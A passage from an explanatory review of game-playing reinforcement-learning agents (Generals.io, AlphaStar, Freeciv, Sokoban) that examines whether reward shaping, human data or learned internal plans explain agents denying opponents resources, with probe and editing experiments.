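The divisor keeps each φ between -1 and 1. Since log(own/enemy) equals log(own) - log(enemy), the score goes up whenever the enemy's total goes down. Suppose each player has 100 cells, so that the log-ratio for land starts at zero:

| Change | Own land | Enemy land | New log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes 10 neutral cells | 110 | 100 | 0.095 |
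| The enemy loses 10 cells and the agent gains none | 100 | 90 | 0.105 |
| The agent takes 10 enemy cells | 110 | 90 | 0.201 |

Cutting the enemy's land by 10 cells is worth slightly more than gaining 10 cells, and taking 10 cells from the enemy is worth about twice as much.

The army term can even reward the agent for losing units. If the agent has 120 units and the enemy 100, and each loses 50 in a fight, the ratio of the agent's army to the enemy's rises from 1.2 to 1.4, so the potential rewards the trade. If the agent had been behind, the same trade would have lowered its score.

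The reward formula thus included denial, much as OpenAI's did by subtracting the enemy's reward. Unlike that subtraction, potential-based rewards cancel out over a whole game and leave the best policies unchanged. In practice they still affected what the agent learned. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) states that the guarantee holds in the limit and does not cover the path that training takes with finite computing power. When the researchers changed the weights on land, army and castles, they got visibly different players. One expanded harder, another hoarded army and a third prioritised castles.

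### Self-play without the score

Without shaping, self-play always led to the same aggressive style, in which the agent mostly gathered army and attacked. According to Straka, the agent that only imitated humans ranked around 150th on the public ladder, and unshaped self-play raised it to around 100th. But players who defended well could hold off the attacks and build a lasting advantage.

The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of its games against the unshaped one. It expanded its territory far more effectively, and shaped agents sometimes invested in a castle, which the unshaped agent never did. The agent then trained against a small pool of earlier agents, and the final version ranked among the top 25 players.

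The final agent was good at turning a small lead into a large one. Straka and Schmid describe it attacking enemy land just before the 50-turn production step, so that the new units went to the agent and not to the enemy. They list this among its emergent behaviours, but the behaviour had at least three possible sources. Human experts take enemy land too, so the agent could have learned this from their games. The potential also rewarded every captured cell. And the extra units help to win, which the agent would have been rewarded for even without the potential.

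Human play may have had an especially lasting influence, because during self-play the researchers updated only the parts of the network that output moves and estimate who will win. They kept the main body, which turns the board into the features those parts use, as it was after training on human games.

In one recorded game the agent kept capturing castles while under attack. An agent that valued castles for their own sake might do this, and the castle term had the largest weight in the potential. But Straka and Schmid describe a more general fault, in which the agent got stuck attacking, defending or taking castles without balancing the three. One game isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

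### Winning as the only reward

The 2026 agent started from random play and used no human games. It received +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and no other reward, although its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. The researchers set the discount factor to 1, so a win counted just as much however many turns away it was.

Straka also objects that a discount makes the timing of the result matter. A losing agent would stall to postpone its -1 when it should be gambling on a comeback, and a winning agent would take risks to collect its +1 sooner.

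As in the castle example, the value function links a move to the distant result, here perhaps by learning that players with more land tend to win. In this agent's settings, a change in the predicted result one turn after a move counts 90 per cent as much as an immediate one, falling to 35 per cent after 10 turns and 12 per cent after 20. The learned estimate serves the same purpose as Φ in the 2025 agent, but no person decided what should go into it.

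The final agent learned that estimate by training on four graphics processors for a week. It played about 40 billion turns, hundreds of times as much experience as the 2025 agent had.

During a two-month test on the public ladder, from April to June 2026, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18, counting some later games. In separate games it beat the 2025 agent 22–1, and the one loss came from a connection failure. Other developers have since built on the published code, and by the time Straka wrote his account the agent was second on the ladder.

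So an agent rewarded only for winning need not play with the crude aggression seen in 2025. However, comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers also dropped the human games and the opponent pool, changed the network and made the simulator about ten thousand times faster.

### The controlled comparison

Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained eight smaller agents from scratch on 18-by-18 boards to isolate the effect of the reward. Four were rewarded only for the game's result. The other four also received potential-based shaping rewards for land and army, each with a weight of 0.3. Each shaped run was paired with an unshaped run that used the same random seed, and everything else was the same.

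| Point in training | Average lead of the shaped agents, in Elo points | Shaped agents' share of direct games |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (5,000 updates) | about 150 | 75% |
| 48 hours (10,000 updates) | about 90 | 65% |

A lead of 150 Elo points corresponds to winning about 70 per cent of games. The average at 48 hours combines two pairs in which the agents were level with two in which the shaped agent still led, by 152 and 219 points.

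If shaping mostly speeds up learning, the shaped agent's lead should shrink with training. At the start, the value function is untrained and predicts roughly the same result everywhere. The prediction error after a move is then just the change in Φ, so the agent first learns to gain land and army and to reduce the enemy's. As training continues, the value function learns to predict the shaped reward, including the final term that offsets the earlier ones, and the Φ terms drop out of the error. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of value, which matters less as the agent's own estimate improves.

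For about the first 1,500 updates, the shaped agents were behind on average. The researchers do not explain this, but it may be because the generals started only a few steps apart when training began. At that distance, a quick attack matters more than a lead in land.

*Action Guidance* (2020) used reward shaping only as a learning aid in µRTS, a small simulator for strategy games. An auxiliary agent learned from shaped rewards and guided a main agent that learned only from the real objective. The main agent kept most of the learning speed that shaping gives and eventually optimised the real objective, whereas agents trained directly on shaped rewards sometimes optimised those rewards instead.

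The Generals.io comparison supports the view that reward terms can save time without being the source of a strong strategy. It does not show that the two groups learned the same strategy, because Elo measures how often an agent wins, and two equally rated agents can differ in how much territory they take from the enemy. The rating gap also remained in at least one pair. Straka, Lisý and Schmid hypothesise that it would narrow further with more training, but they did not train an agent with reward shaping at the scale of their final agent.

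Straka describes another comparison, in which shaping made learning slower at first and less stable later. The eight runs reproduced the slow start but not the later decline, so the case against shaping is weaker than Straka's account suggests. The result also applies only to shaping that is guaranteed not to change the optimal policy. OpenAI Five's reward for towers was never subtracted at the end of a game, so its influence would not necessarily have faded with more training.

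### Castles and the army score

The comparison reveals even less about castles. Its potential had no castle term, and its army term discouraged taking them in the short run. Suppose both players have 200 units and the agent spends 45 on a neutral castle. With the published scaling, in which φ(army) reaches its maximum at a ratio of 1.6, the army part of the potential changes by

0.3 × log(155/200) / log(1.6) = -0.16

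while the single extra cell adds almost nothing. If the enemy buys the castle, the agent's score rises by the same 0.16. The immediate payment therefore favours letting the enemy take it, even if the castle later helps the enemy to win. An agent that contested castles under this reward would have had to learn their value from later consequences.

### What people still designed

Without the reward terms, training still included some human guidance, such as a curriculum of increasingly difficult conditions. An untrained agent on a full-size board almost never finds the enemy general by accident, so it would have had hardly any wins to learn from. The researchers began with generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, up to 17 to 28 steps. The agent advanced a stage when it won at least 60 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

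OpenAI had weakened Roshan for a similar reason, to let its agents discover a reward they would otherwise have missed. Neither change added a new reward, but each influenced which successes the agent experienced first. In Generals.io, these were short attacks on a nearby general.

The researchers also chose what the agent should remember, so the network did not have to learn this for itself. Its inputs recorded every castle, mountain and general it had discovered, which cells it had seen, and where and how long ago it had last seen enemy units.

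Some of the agent's inputs bear directly on denial. It received the opponent's current land and army totals, the history of both over the previous 512 turns, and the game's position in its 50-turn production cycle. Human players can get most of this from the scoreboard and turn counter, but the designers presented it in an easy-to-use form. Nothing rewarded the agent for reducing the opponent's land total, but it received that total every turn, and it would have been one of the easiest signals to connect with winning.

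### A guess about the hidden general

The 2026 agent uses a transformer, a type of network that represents the board as patches, here 3 by 3 cells each. Its attention heads determine how much information each part of the network draws from each patch. Straka, Lisý and Schmid looked at the 56 heads that feed the network's prediction of who will win. Most had no clear interpretation, but one head tended to attend most strongly to patches near the enemy general, even while it was still out of sight.

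They measured this over 2,048 self-play games, or 1.5 million turns:

| Stage of the game | On the general's patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would land on the right patch 1.6 per cent of the time and within one patch 12 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the most accurate of 56 heads, which would make a weak result look stronger, but selection alone could hardly raise accuracy within one patch from 12 per cent to 79.

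Simpler reasoning could account for some of the accuracy. The rules keep the generals apart, so a player's own position excludes part of the board. After contact, the direction of the enemy's units gives another clue. Straka, Lisý and Schmid did not compare the head with a simple rule based on these facts.

They caution that the result does not show that the head influences the agent's choice of moves. One reason for doubt is that the network predicts the winner from the part that this head feeds, but chooses its moves from the parts that represent the board. The head's information could reach the moves through the one remaining layer, or it could affect only the prediction. One could test this by switching the head off, or redirecting its attention to the wrong patch, and checking whether the agent's armies still go the right way.

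Even a successful intervention would concern only the general, whose capture the reward already implies. Straka mentions a head that is more relevant to denial. It tracked castles early in the game but behaved completely differently once the agent had found the enemy general. One might expect such a change if castles mattered to the agent only as a means of winning, because it could now see how to win. But this is an informal observation of a single head, and attention to castles does not show that the agent wants to keep them from the enemy.

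### The missing evidence on castles

The agent's victories don't show that it practised denial. The 2025 agent trained without reward shaping ranked around 100th on the ladder without taking a castle, so an agent can beat most human players without competing for every resource. The 2026 agent was far stronger, but its strength could have come from better attacks, better guesses about hidden armies or more efficient expansion.

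The 2026 paper and its supplement report no figures on how often the agent took castles from the enemy, recaptured lost ones or interrupted an enemy's attempt on a neutral one. The researchers released the replays of all 1,147 rated games, but no one appears to have published an analysis of them for these events.

Such an analysis would be fairly easy, because each replay contains the starting board and every move, so a program can reconstruct who owned each castle on each turn. The most useful cases would be those where the agent gave up neutral land or a good attack to keep a castle from the enemy. Applying the same count to the eight agents from the controlled comparison would show whether shaping had changed how they play as well as their ratings.

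The rule-change test described earlier for an invented castle could also be run in Generals.io. Researchers could make castles stop producing units and see whether the agent still gave up 40 units to take them after further training. *Generals bot competition* (Arnold, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers have already altered the game's rules.

All these results come from one-on-one games. The released simulator also supports two-against-two and free-for-all games, but Straka, Lisý and Schmid left learning in those modes for future work. Denial may have a different value in those modes. In a free-for-all, a player who loses 20 units to destroy 20 of a rival's leaves both of them weaker relative to everyone who stayed out of the fight.

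## StarCraft II and Freeciv: agents that start from human knowledge

The 2025 Generals.io agent was trained on human games before it played against itself, so it may have learned some of its habits from people. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Its main reward was for winning and included nothing for hurting the enemy's economy. But it was first trained to imitate human players, who routinely hurt the enemy's economy, and DeepMind then penalised it for playing differently from them.

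In StarCraft II, workers gather the resources needed for buildings, technology and an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Human players commonly deny the enemy resources in two ways. They harass, sending a few units into the enemy's base to kill workers and reduce its income, and they contest expansions, the new bases that players build next to untouched resources.

### How human play entered the training

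*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes an agent that received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, without discounting.

Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained networks to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players. They then refined the networks on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. These "supervised" agents already ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

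During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from the supervised agent's. Suppose people raid the enemy's workers 10 per cent of the time in a situation where raiding has no effect on who wins. An agent trained only on results would have no reason to keep the habit. But the penalty is smallest when the agent also raids 10 per cent of the time, so training would preserve it. This complicates the rule-change test proposed for the castle. If researchers made raids useless but kept the penalty during further training, the agent might go on raiding, and they could mistake imitation for terminal value.

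The main agents could also earn extra rewards for following a human strategy. The researchers took a random human game and summarised it by the first 20 units and buildings the player made, plus everything that appeared later. They rewarded the agent for matching this summary, and each type of extra reward was active a quarter of the time. These rewards covered only what the agent built, but an agent that follows a raider's build order will have raiding units early, which makes it easier for the agent to discover raiding.

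### The league

AlphaStar trained in a league of agents that included saved copies of earlier ones. The main agents trained to beat the whole league, and faced their hardest opponents most often. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, the chance of picking that opponent was proportional to (1 - x)^p. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would be picked 25 times as often as one it beat 90 per cent of the time.

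Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. If an exploiter found a raid that worked, the main agent would keep facing that raid until the agent learned to protect its workers. Competition could therefore create new reasons for denial, as it did in hide-and-seek. But the exploiters started as copies of the supervised agent, and the researchers repeatedly reset them to it, so the search for weaknesses kept restarting from human play.

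After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components of this system in shorter runs on one map, using only the Protoss, one of the game's three "races". The ratings below use a scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in bot scores 418 and the "Elite" bot scores 603. From the third row on, each row adds one component to the row above.

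| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest bot. Human games also helped during reinforcement learning, which added 464 points to the imitating agent when the penalty kept it close to human play, but only 84 when it was free to drift. In an October 2019 article, also called *AlphaStar*, DeepMind explained that an agent with no prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies, because it must take thousands of actions before learning whether it has won.

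That judgement may not hold for other games or larger budgets, since the later Generals.io agent became superhuman without human data. But small budgets remain a problem in StarCraft II. *Two-Bridge* (2026) trained agents from scratch on small tasks that combined navigation and combat. After 10 million steps on consumer hardware, the agents still performed poorly in most settings.

Reinforcement learning can also improve on imitation without playing new games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents entirely on recorded human games, and its best agents won 90 per cent of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. Such an agent can learn which human habits, including raids, tend to win, without having to invent them.

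None of these ratings measures denial. An agent rated 149 might never raid because it cannot build and steer a raiding force, so its failure to raid would be weak evidence about where AlphaStar's raids came from. Vinyals and colleagues published the mix of units that agents built, but not how many workers they killed or expansions they prevented.

One ablation could still bear on harassment. During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's. Agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 per cent for agents whose value function received only their own observations. The extra information may have helped training to credit raids whose effects the raiding agent mostly could not see, as with the ramps in hide-and-seek.

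### Two Oracles and a worker rush

*AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, describes one clear case of denial by an earlier version of the agent, which beat two professionals 5–0 each. Its training league at first favoured quick, risky attacks. Later strategies included sacrificing two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy.

The sacrifice makes this stronger evidence of denial than an ordinary attack, and the tactic's late appearance suggests that reinforcement learning made it more common once it began to win. But human players also raid workers with Oracles, so the agents may have learned the raid from replays and used it more as their opponents changed. Some agents in this version also had extra objectives, such as building more of a particular unit. DeepMind did not say whether any had a bonus for Oracles, which would have made losing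 two of them less of a sacrifice. It did not report how many such raids occurred, and neither of its articles describes a fight over an expansion.

Professional players' impressions don't establish how much AlphaStar copied from humans. MaNa, who lost to the January version, was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay", while Kelazhur called the October version's style "entirely its own". An agent could combine units in new ways and still raid workers as people do.

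*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) records the human origin of some of its agents' attacks. The project rebuilt AlphaStar's method with a small fraction of the computing power. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. To get more variety, the researchers sorted human replays by unit or strategy and fine-tuned six separate models on them. One model learned the worker rush, an early attack with a player's own workers, and the researchers used it as the starting point for an exploiter. They had selected the rush from human games, though a spectator might think the agents had invented it by competing.

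### Freeciv and misleading scores

Language models start with a different kind of human knowledge, learned from huge amounts of text that probably includes advice on strategy games. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to play Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on *Civilization* in which players found cities, research technologies, and negotiate or fight with their neighbours. The model played 120-turn games against three built-in bots.

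Freeciv displays a running score based on several things, including citizens, technologies and wonders. Using it as a reward would give the agent feedback throughout the game, but a high score now can lead to a poor result later. In the main version of the rules, a city gives up two citizens to produce Settlers, the unit that founds new cities. The score can therefore drop when the player does something that will help many turns later.

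Liu and colleagues call two positions a "scoreboard trap" if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. To measure how common traps are, they saved positions from 40 games, had the built-in bots play each position to the end eight times, and averaged its final scores. They then paired positions from different games that were at most ten turns apart, keeping only pairs whose averages differed by more than twice their combined standard error. In 26 per cent of these pairs, the position with the higher current score had the lower average final score.

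They applied similar methods to seven other games:

| Game | Current measure | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of remaining pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points | 18% |
| Freeciv | Score | 26% |
| 2048 | Score | 31% |
| Go on a small board | Area | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

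These rates depend partly on who finishes the games, and several of the programs were deliberately weak. A familiar strategy explains Othello's high rate. Good players often keep few discs in the middle of the game to leave the opponent fewer good moves. A reward for the current lead in discs would discourage this form of denial.

In Freeciv, traps made up 55 per cent of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8 per cent in the last. Among games that began from the same position, about a fifth of pairs were still traps up to turn 69, so differences between maps do not explain all of them.

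Language models' general knowledge did not help them avoid these traps. Five recent OpenAI models chose the better position in 26 to 34 per cent of trap pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but in about 80 per cent of other pairs. Warning them that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps only slightly.

### Learning from replayed positions

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model as a judge, using 10,800 pairs of positions labelled with the final scores each position led to. It ranked 77.5 per cent of new trap pairs correctly. In a smaller comparison, a judge trained on replayed outcomes reached 61 per cent. A judge trained on a leading model's opinions about the same pairs reached 39 per cent, having largely learned that model's mistakes.

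The researchers turned the judge into a reward by comparing the agent's position with four reference positions whose final scores they knew. For example, if those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives the agent's position an average 50 per cent chance of beating them, the position's estimated value Φ is 25. Training credits an action with the changes in Φ that follow it, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and finally corrects for the gap between Φ and the real final score. Φ resembles the potential in potential-based shaping, except that the judge learned it from replayed games.

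Training began with positions near the end of the game and moved to earlier ones in stages. The judge helped most in the stage with 80 turns left. Agents trained with it improved by 8.9 points in that stage, compared with 5.0 for those rewarded only for their final score and 0.8 for those rewarded for the current score.

The advantage did not carry over to full games, where the judge alone gave a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 from the current score. Using a simpler reward early in each game and the judge later gave the largest gain, about 5.2 points. The finished agents were still almost equal, with final scores of 23.4 for the best combined reward, 23.3 for the current score and 23.2 for the final score alone. Gains are measured from each agent's level at the start of the stage, so a larger gain need not produce a better player.

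The trained agents all scored far higher than the untrained model, which averaged 7.4 points. Opponents eliminated the untrained model in 30 per cent of games and the agent with the best combined reward in 4 per cent. Illegal moves fell from 6 per cent of decisions to less than 1 per cent.

None of these results measures how much the agent deprived its rivals. The agent's objective was its own final score, which, unlike OpenAI Five's reward, did not subtract what opponents gained. The agent should therefore attack a rival only when doing so raises its own score, for example by capturing a city. It may have survived more often because it defended better, but Liu and colleagues did not count captured cities, blocked settlements or attacks on rivals' resources.

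### Separating copied denial from learned denial

If the Freeciv agent did start seizing its rivals' resources, it might be following advice its language model had learned before the agent's training. AlphaStar was trained on games in which people raided workers. In both cases, reinforcement learning could have created the objective or just made a habit copied from people more frequent, and the behaviour would look the same either way.

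Researchers could train a second StarCraft II agent only on human games without worker raids. Removing all the human data would make the comparison unfair, because the agent could barely play without it. Han and colleagues' sorted replays suggest that this filtering is practical. The two agents would need the same win/loss reward, computing budget and network. The second agent's exploiters and its penalty for departing from human play would also have to use the filtered games. Otherwise, its opponents could reintroduce raids, or the penalty could push it towards raiding.

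The researchers would then compare the agents at equal ratings and against the same opponents. They would need to measure how often each agent raids when it has the chance, what it gives up to do so and how much income the enemy loses. Measuring this before reinforcement learning starts, and regularly during it, would show whether raids appeared, became more common or only persisted.

If the filtered agent learned to raid about as often as the unfiltered one, competition for wins would be enough to produce the tactic. If it never did, an agent probably needed human examples to discover raiding within that training budget. The unfiltered agent might still raid only because raids win games. To check, the researchers could apply the rule-change test: make lost workers reappear at once, remove the imitation penalty and train the agent further.

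Filtering everything a language model has read about strategy games would be much harder. A more practical start would be to count the model's acts of denial before and after training, and again under rules that make the usual advice wrong. Liu and colleagues tested their judge on a second set of Freeciv rules, where it ranked 59 per cent of trap pairs correctly, but they did not report such a test of the agent.

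## Sokoban: testing whether an internal plan drives behaviour

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle, so the agent has no opponent whose objectives it could deny, but researchers have used it for the causal test that the team-game studies lack. Raiman and colleagues only decoded OpenAI Five's hidden state, while Bush and colleagues decoded a Sokoban agent's plan and then changed it.

### The puzzle and the agent

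The player moves around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and has to get four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, +10 for getting all four into place and -0.01 for every step. These rewards define the objective but not the route, since they don't specify which box should go to which target and include no specific penalty for blocking a corridor.

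The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has no built-in puzzle simulator or search procedure. Each of its three recurrent layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

An agent could play Sokoban well using many learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

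### Decoding the routes

The researchers guessed that the agent stored its plan square by square. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The probes used one layer's activations, either at that square alone or in the three-by-three patch around it. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself.

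The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always guessed it would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages separate scores for the five answers and has a maximum of 1. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| What the probe received | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The agent's activity for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
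| A three-by-three patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The agent's activity for the same patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square contains little information about where a box will go. Using a larger patch doubled the baseline's score but added much less to the score from the agent's activity. The network had apparently already gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored it at each square.

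The agent also doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Probes trained to predict its action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better when given its internal activity than when given the raw board. The plan is more like a map of the board with directions marked on its squares.

These arrows, when the researchers drew them, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Each route grew forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts met. Sometimes the agent first formed a route through a corridor where it could not get behind the box to push, then replaced that route with a longer one. The agent formed a new route if the researchers added a wall across the planned one, but it sometimes kept the old route if they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

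Those are selected examples, but the researchers also measured how plans changed with extra thinking time. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 ticks before it could move. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately.

The extra time also helped the agent solve puzzles. In one set of levels, the obvious first push put a box on a target but blocked a corridor containing another box and target. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of thinking time to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if its search had to spread back from the far end of the corridor. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a DRC agent had learned to give itself thinking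 time by pacing around.

### Changing the route

The agent might still not have used the decoded routes to choose its moves, just as OpenAI Five may not have used its tower forecasts. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the routes.

A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying the 32 numbers for a square by a list of learned weights, w. The researchers added the weights for the answer they wanted to the numbers already there, g:

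g' = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

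| Layer edited | Long walk, probe's pattern | Long walk, random pattern | Long push, probe's pattern | Long push, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. Some may have disrupted the short route enough that the agent avoided it. The important result is therefore the gap in success rate between the two kinds of edit, which is large for walking but modest for pushing boxes in the first layer.

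The researchers marked only the first square of the long route. In their examples, the plans decoded after the edits also included the rest of the route, which the network had filled in itself.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In 200 more levels with corridors that were easy to block, the agent solved none without thinking time. Adding an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow into the corridor worked very well, but the arrow for the box worked no better than a random pattern. If the edits had only damaged the network, they would probably not have helped it solve puzzles.

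These experiments establish more than the decoders for OpenAI Five could, showing that the Sokoban agent represents its future steps and that those representations help determine what it does. But the experiments do not show which goal the agent has. Its routes are consistent with a goal of putting boxes on targets, finishing levels or collecting reward. The agent was already rewarded for putting boxes on targets, so even a clear demonstration of that goal would not reveal an emergent objective.

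One result suggests that the search may not depend on any prospect of reward. When the researchers gave the network levels with no agent on the board, it still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it could not move anything. The presence of boxes and targets may be enough to start the search.

### Why short routes usually win

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a separately trained DRC network builds its routes. They found they could read the plan without a probe. The three layers hold 96 numbers per square, and 59 of these represent parts of planned paths. A high value in one might mean, for example, that a box on that square will go right.

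Erasing the stored values of those 59 numbers at each step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Editing the path numbers directly also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing with probes. Direct edits succeeded 86 per cent of the time for boxes and 53 per cent for the agent's own path, compared with 83 and 21 per cent for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to numbers that were correlated with the plan but did not drive it. An edit can therefore fail even if the agent uses the information.

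The network's connections extend each path one square at a time. When a path reaches a wall, they produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps so that an alternative can take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

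This agent usually takes short routes because its network finishes planning them sooner, which can look like a preference for short routes. Its reward did include a penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested for such a preference in a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. When they edited the network's starting state so that each planned path was two squares from completion, the agent took the longer one. When the long path had three squares left and the short one two, it took the short one. The network had apparently not compared the paths' lengths.

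They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and argue that its learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. The path-length result comes from a single artificial level, but it shows how an apparent preference can be a side effect of how an agent computes its plan. An agent that always defends the nearest castle might do so because it finds the route there first, not because it values that castle more.

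### Representing someone else's aim

A defender in a team game needs to predict its opponents' moves as well as plan its own. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in a game with opponents, Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent. With their original probes, they found little evidence of a plan for the rest of the game, but probes limited to the next 16 steps did better. These results were preliminary, and the probes predicted the agent's path, not the ghosts'.

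Other studies have found that an agent's network can contain information about where another agent is going. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), linear probes on one agent's network predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy. The probes were better than chance even at the first step, before the agents had shown where they were heading, so the starting positions probably contained some information about their destinations.

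Agents can also adapt to how capable a partner is without necessarily representing what it is trying to do. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested this kind of adaptation in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, pairing agents with partners they had not met before. Agents with memory delivered 9.43 soups per game if they had trained with partners of varied ability, and 5.8 if they had trained with one partner. Agents without memory delivered 1.08.

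Some designers build a representation of intentions into their systems. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network trained on labelled intentions, such as a partner's intention to pick up an onion, so finding those intentions inside the network would not show that they had emerged from the reward. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) combined several built-in descriptions of an opponent's intent because no single description suited every task. So a researcher who probes only for the enemy's next target might miss an agent that tracks its opponents in another way, such as by counting how many are out of sight.

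A preliminary blog study from 2026, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, used the Sokoban method to test whether an agent represents its partner's intent. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors, with a penalty for colliding, and neither could see the other's goal. A probe's macro F1 score for predicting the partner's corridor rose from 0.344, about the level of chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. But editing the representation only slightly changed the agent's next-move probabilities and did not change its longer-term behaviour.

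The author suspects that the policy used a different pattern from the one the probe found. More simply, the partner's position after five steps may have revealed its corridor, and the post gives no score for a probe trained on the observations alone. The agents also shared one network, so information about the partner could have come from the shared weights rather than from watching it.

Behaviour alone would not settle what an agent is aiming for either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can fail because it lacks the ability to reach its goal, and can behave as expected while pursuing a different one. In the study, a language model had to reach a goal square on a grid. A probe decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct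 on that map. Many of them may therefore have happened because the model was mistaken about where things were, rather than because it was not pursuing the goal. Similarly, a defender that ignores an attack on a castle may have no interest in the castle, or may not have noticed the attack.

### An experiment with defenders

To run the Sokoban test in a team game, researchers could use a map with a northern and a southern castle, and defenders trained only on winning and losing. Scripted attackers would turn towards one castle while the defenders could see them, then disappear behind a hill. From then on, the defenders would observe the same thing whichever castle was the target, so they could identify the target only from memory.

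The researchers would first train a probe to predict the target from the defenders' hidden states. A second probe, trained on current observations, should do no better than chance. Then, in new games where the attackers turned north, the researchers would replace the hidden-state pattern for "north" with the one for "south", using the controls already described for OpenAI Five.

Even if the defenders went south, the pattern might represent their own destination and not the enemy's. Varying the number of troops already guarding the southern castle would help to separate these explanations. The researchers would first check, without edits, that the defenders go to a weakly held castle under attack but leave a strongly held one to its garrison. The edit should then have these effects:

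| What the edited pattern represents | Southern castle weakly held | Southern castle strongly held |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's target, which guides the defence | Defenders go south | Defenders do not go south |
| The defenders' own destination | Defenders go south | Defenders go south |
| The enemy's target, which the policy ignores | No change | No change |

If the results matched the first row, the researchers could combine the edit with the rule-change test by making both castles worthless. This would help show whether the defenders had protected the castles only to win.

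## Keys and chests: when a means is pursued for its own sake

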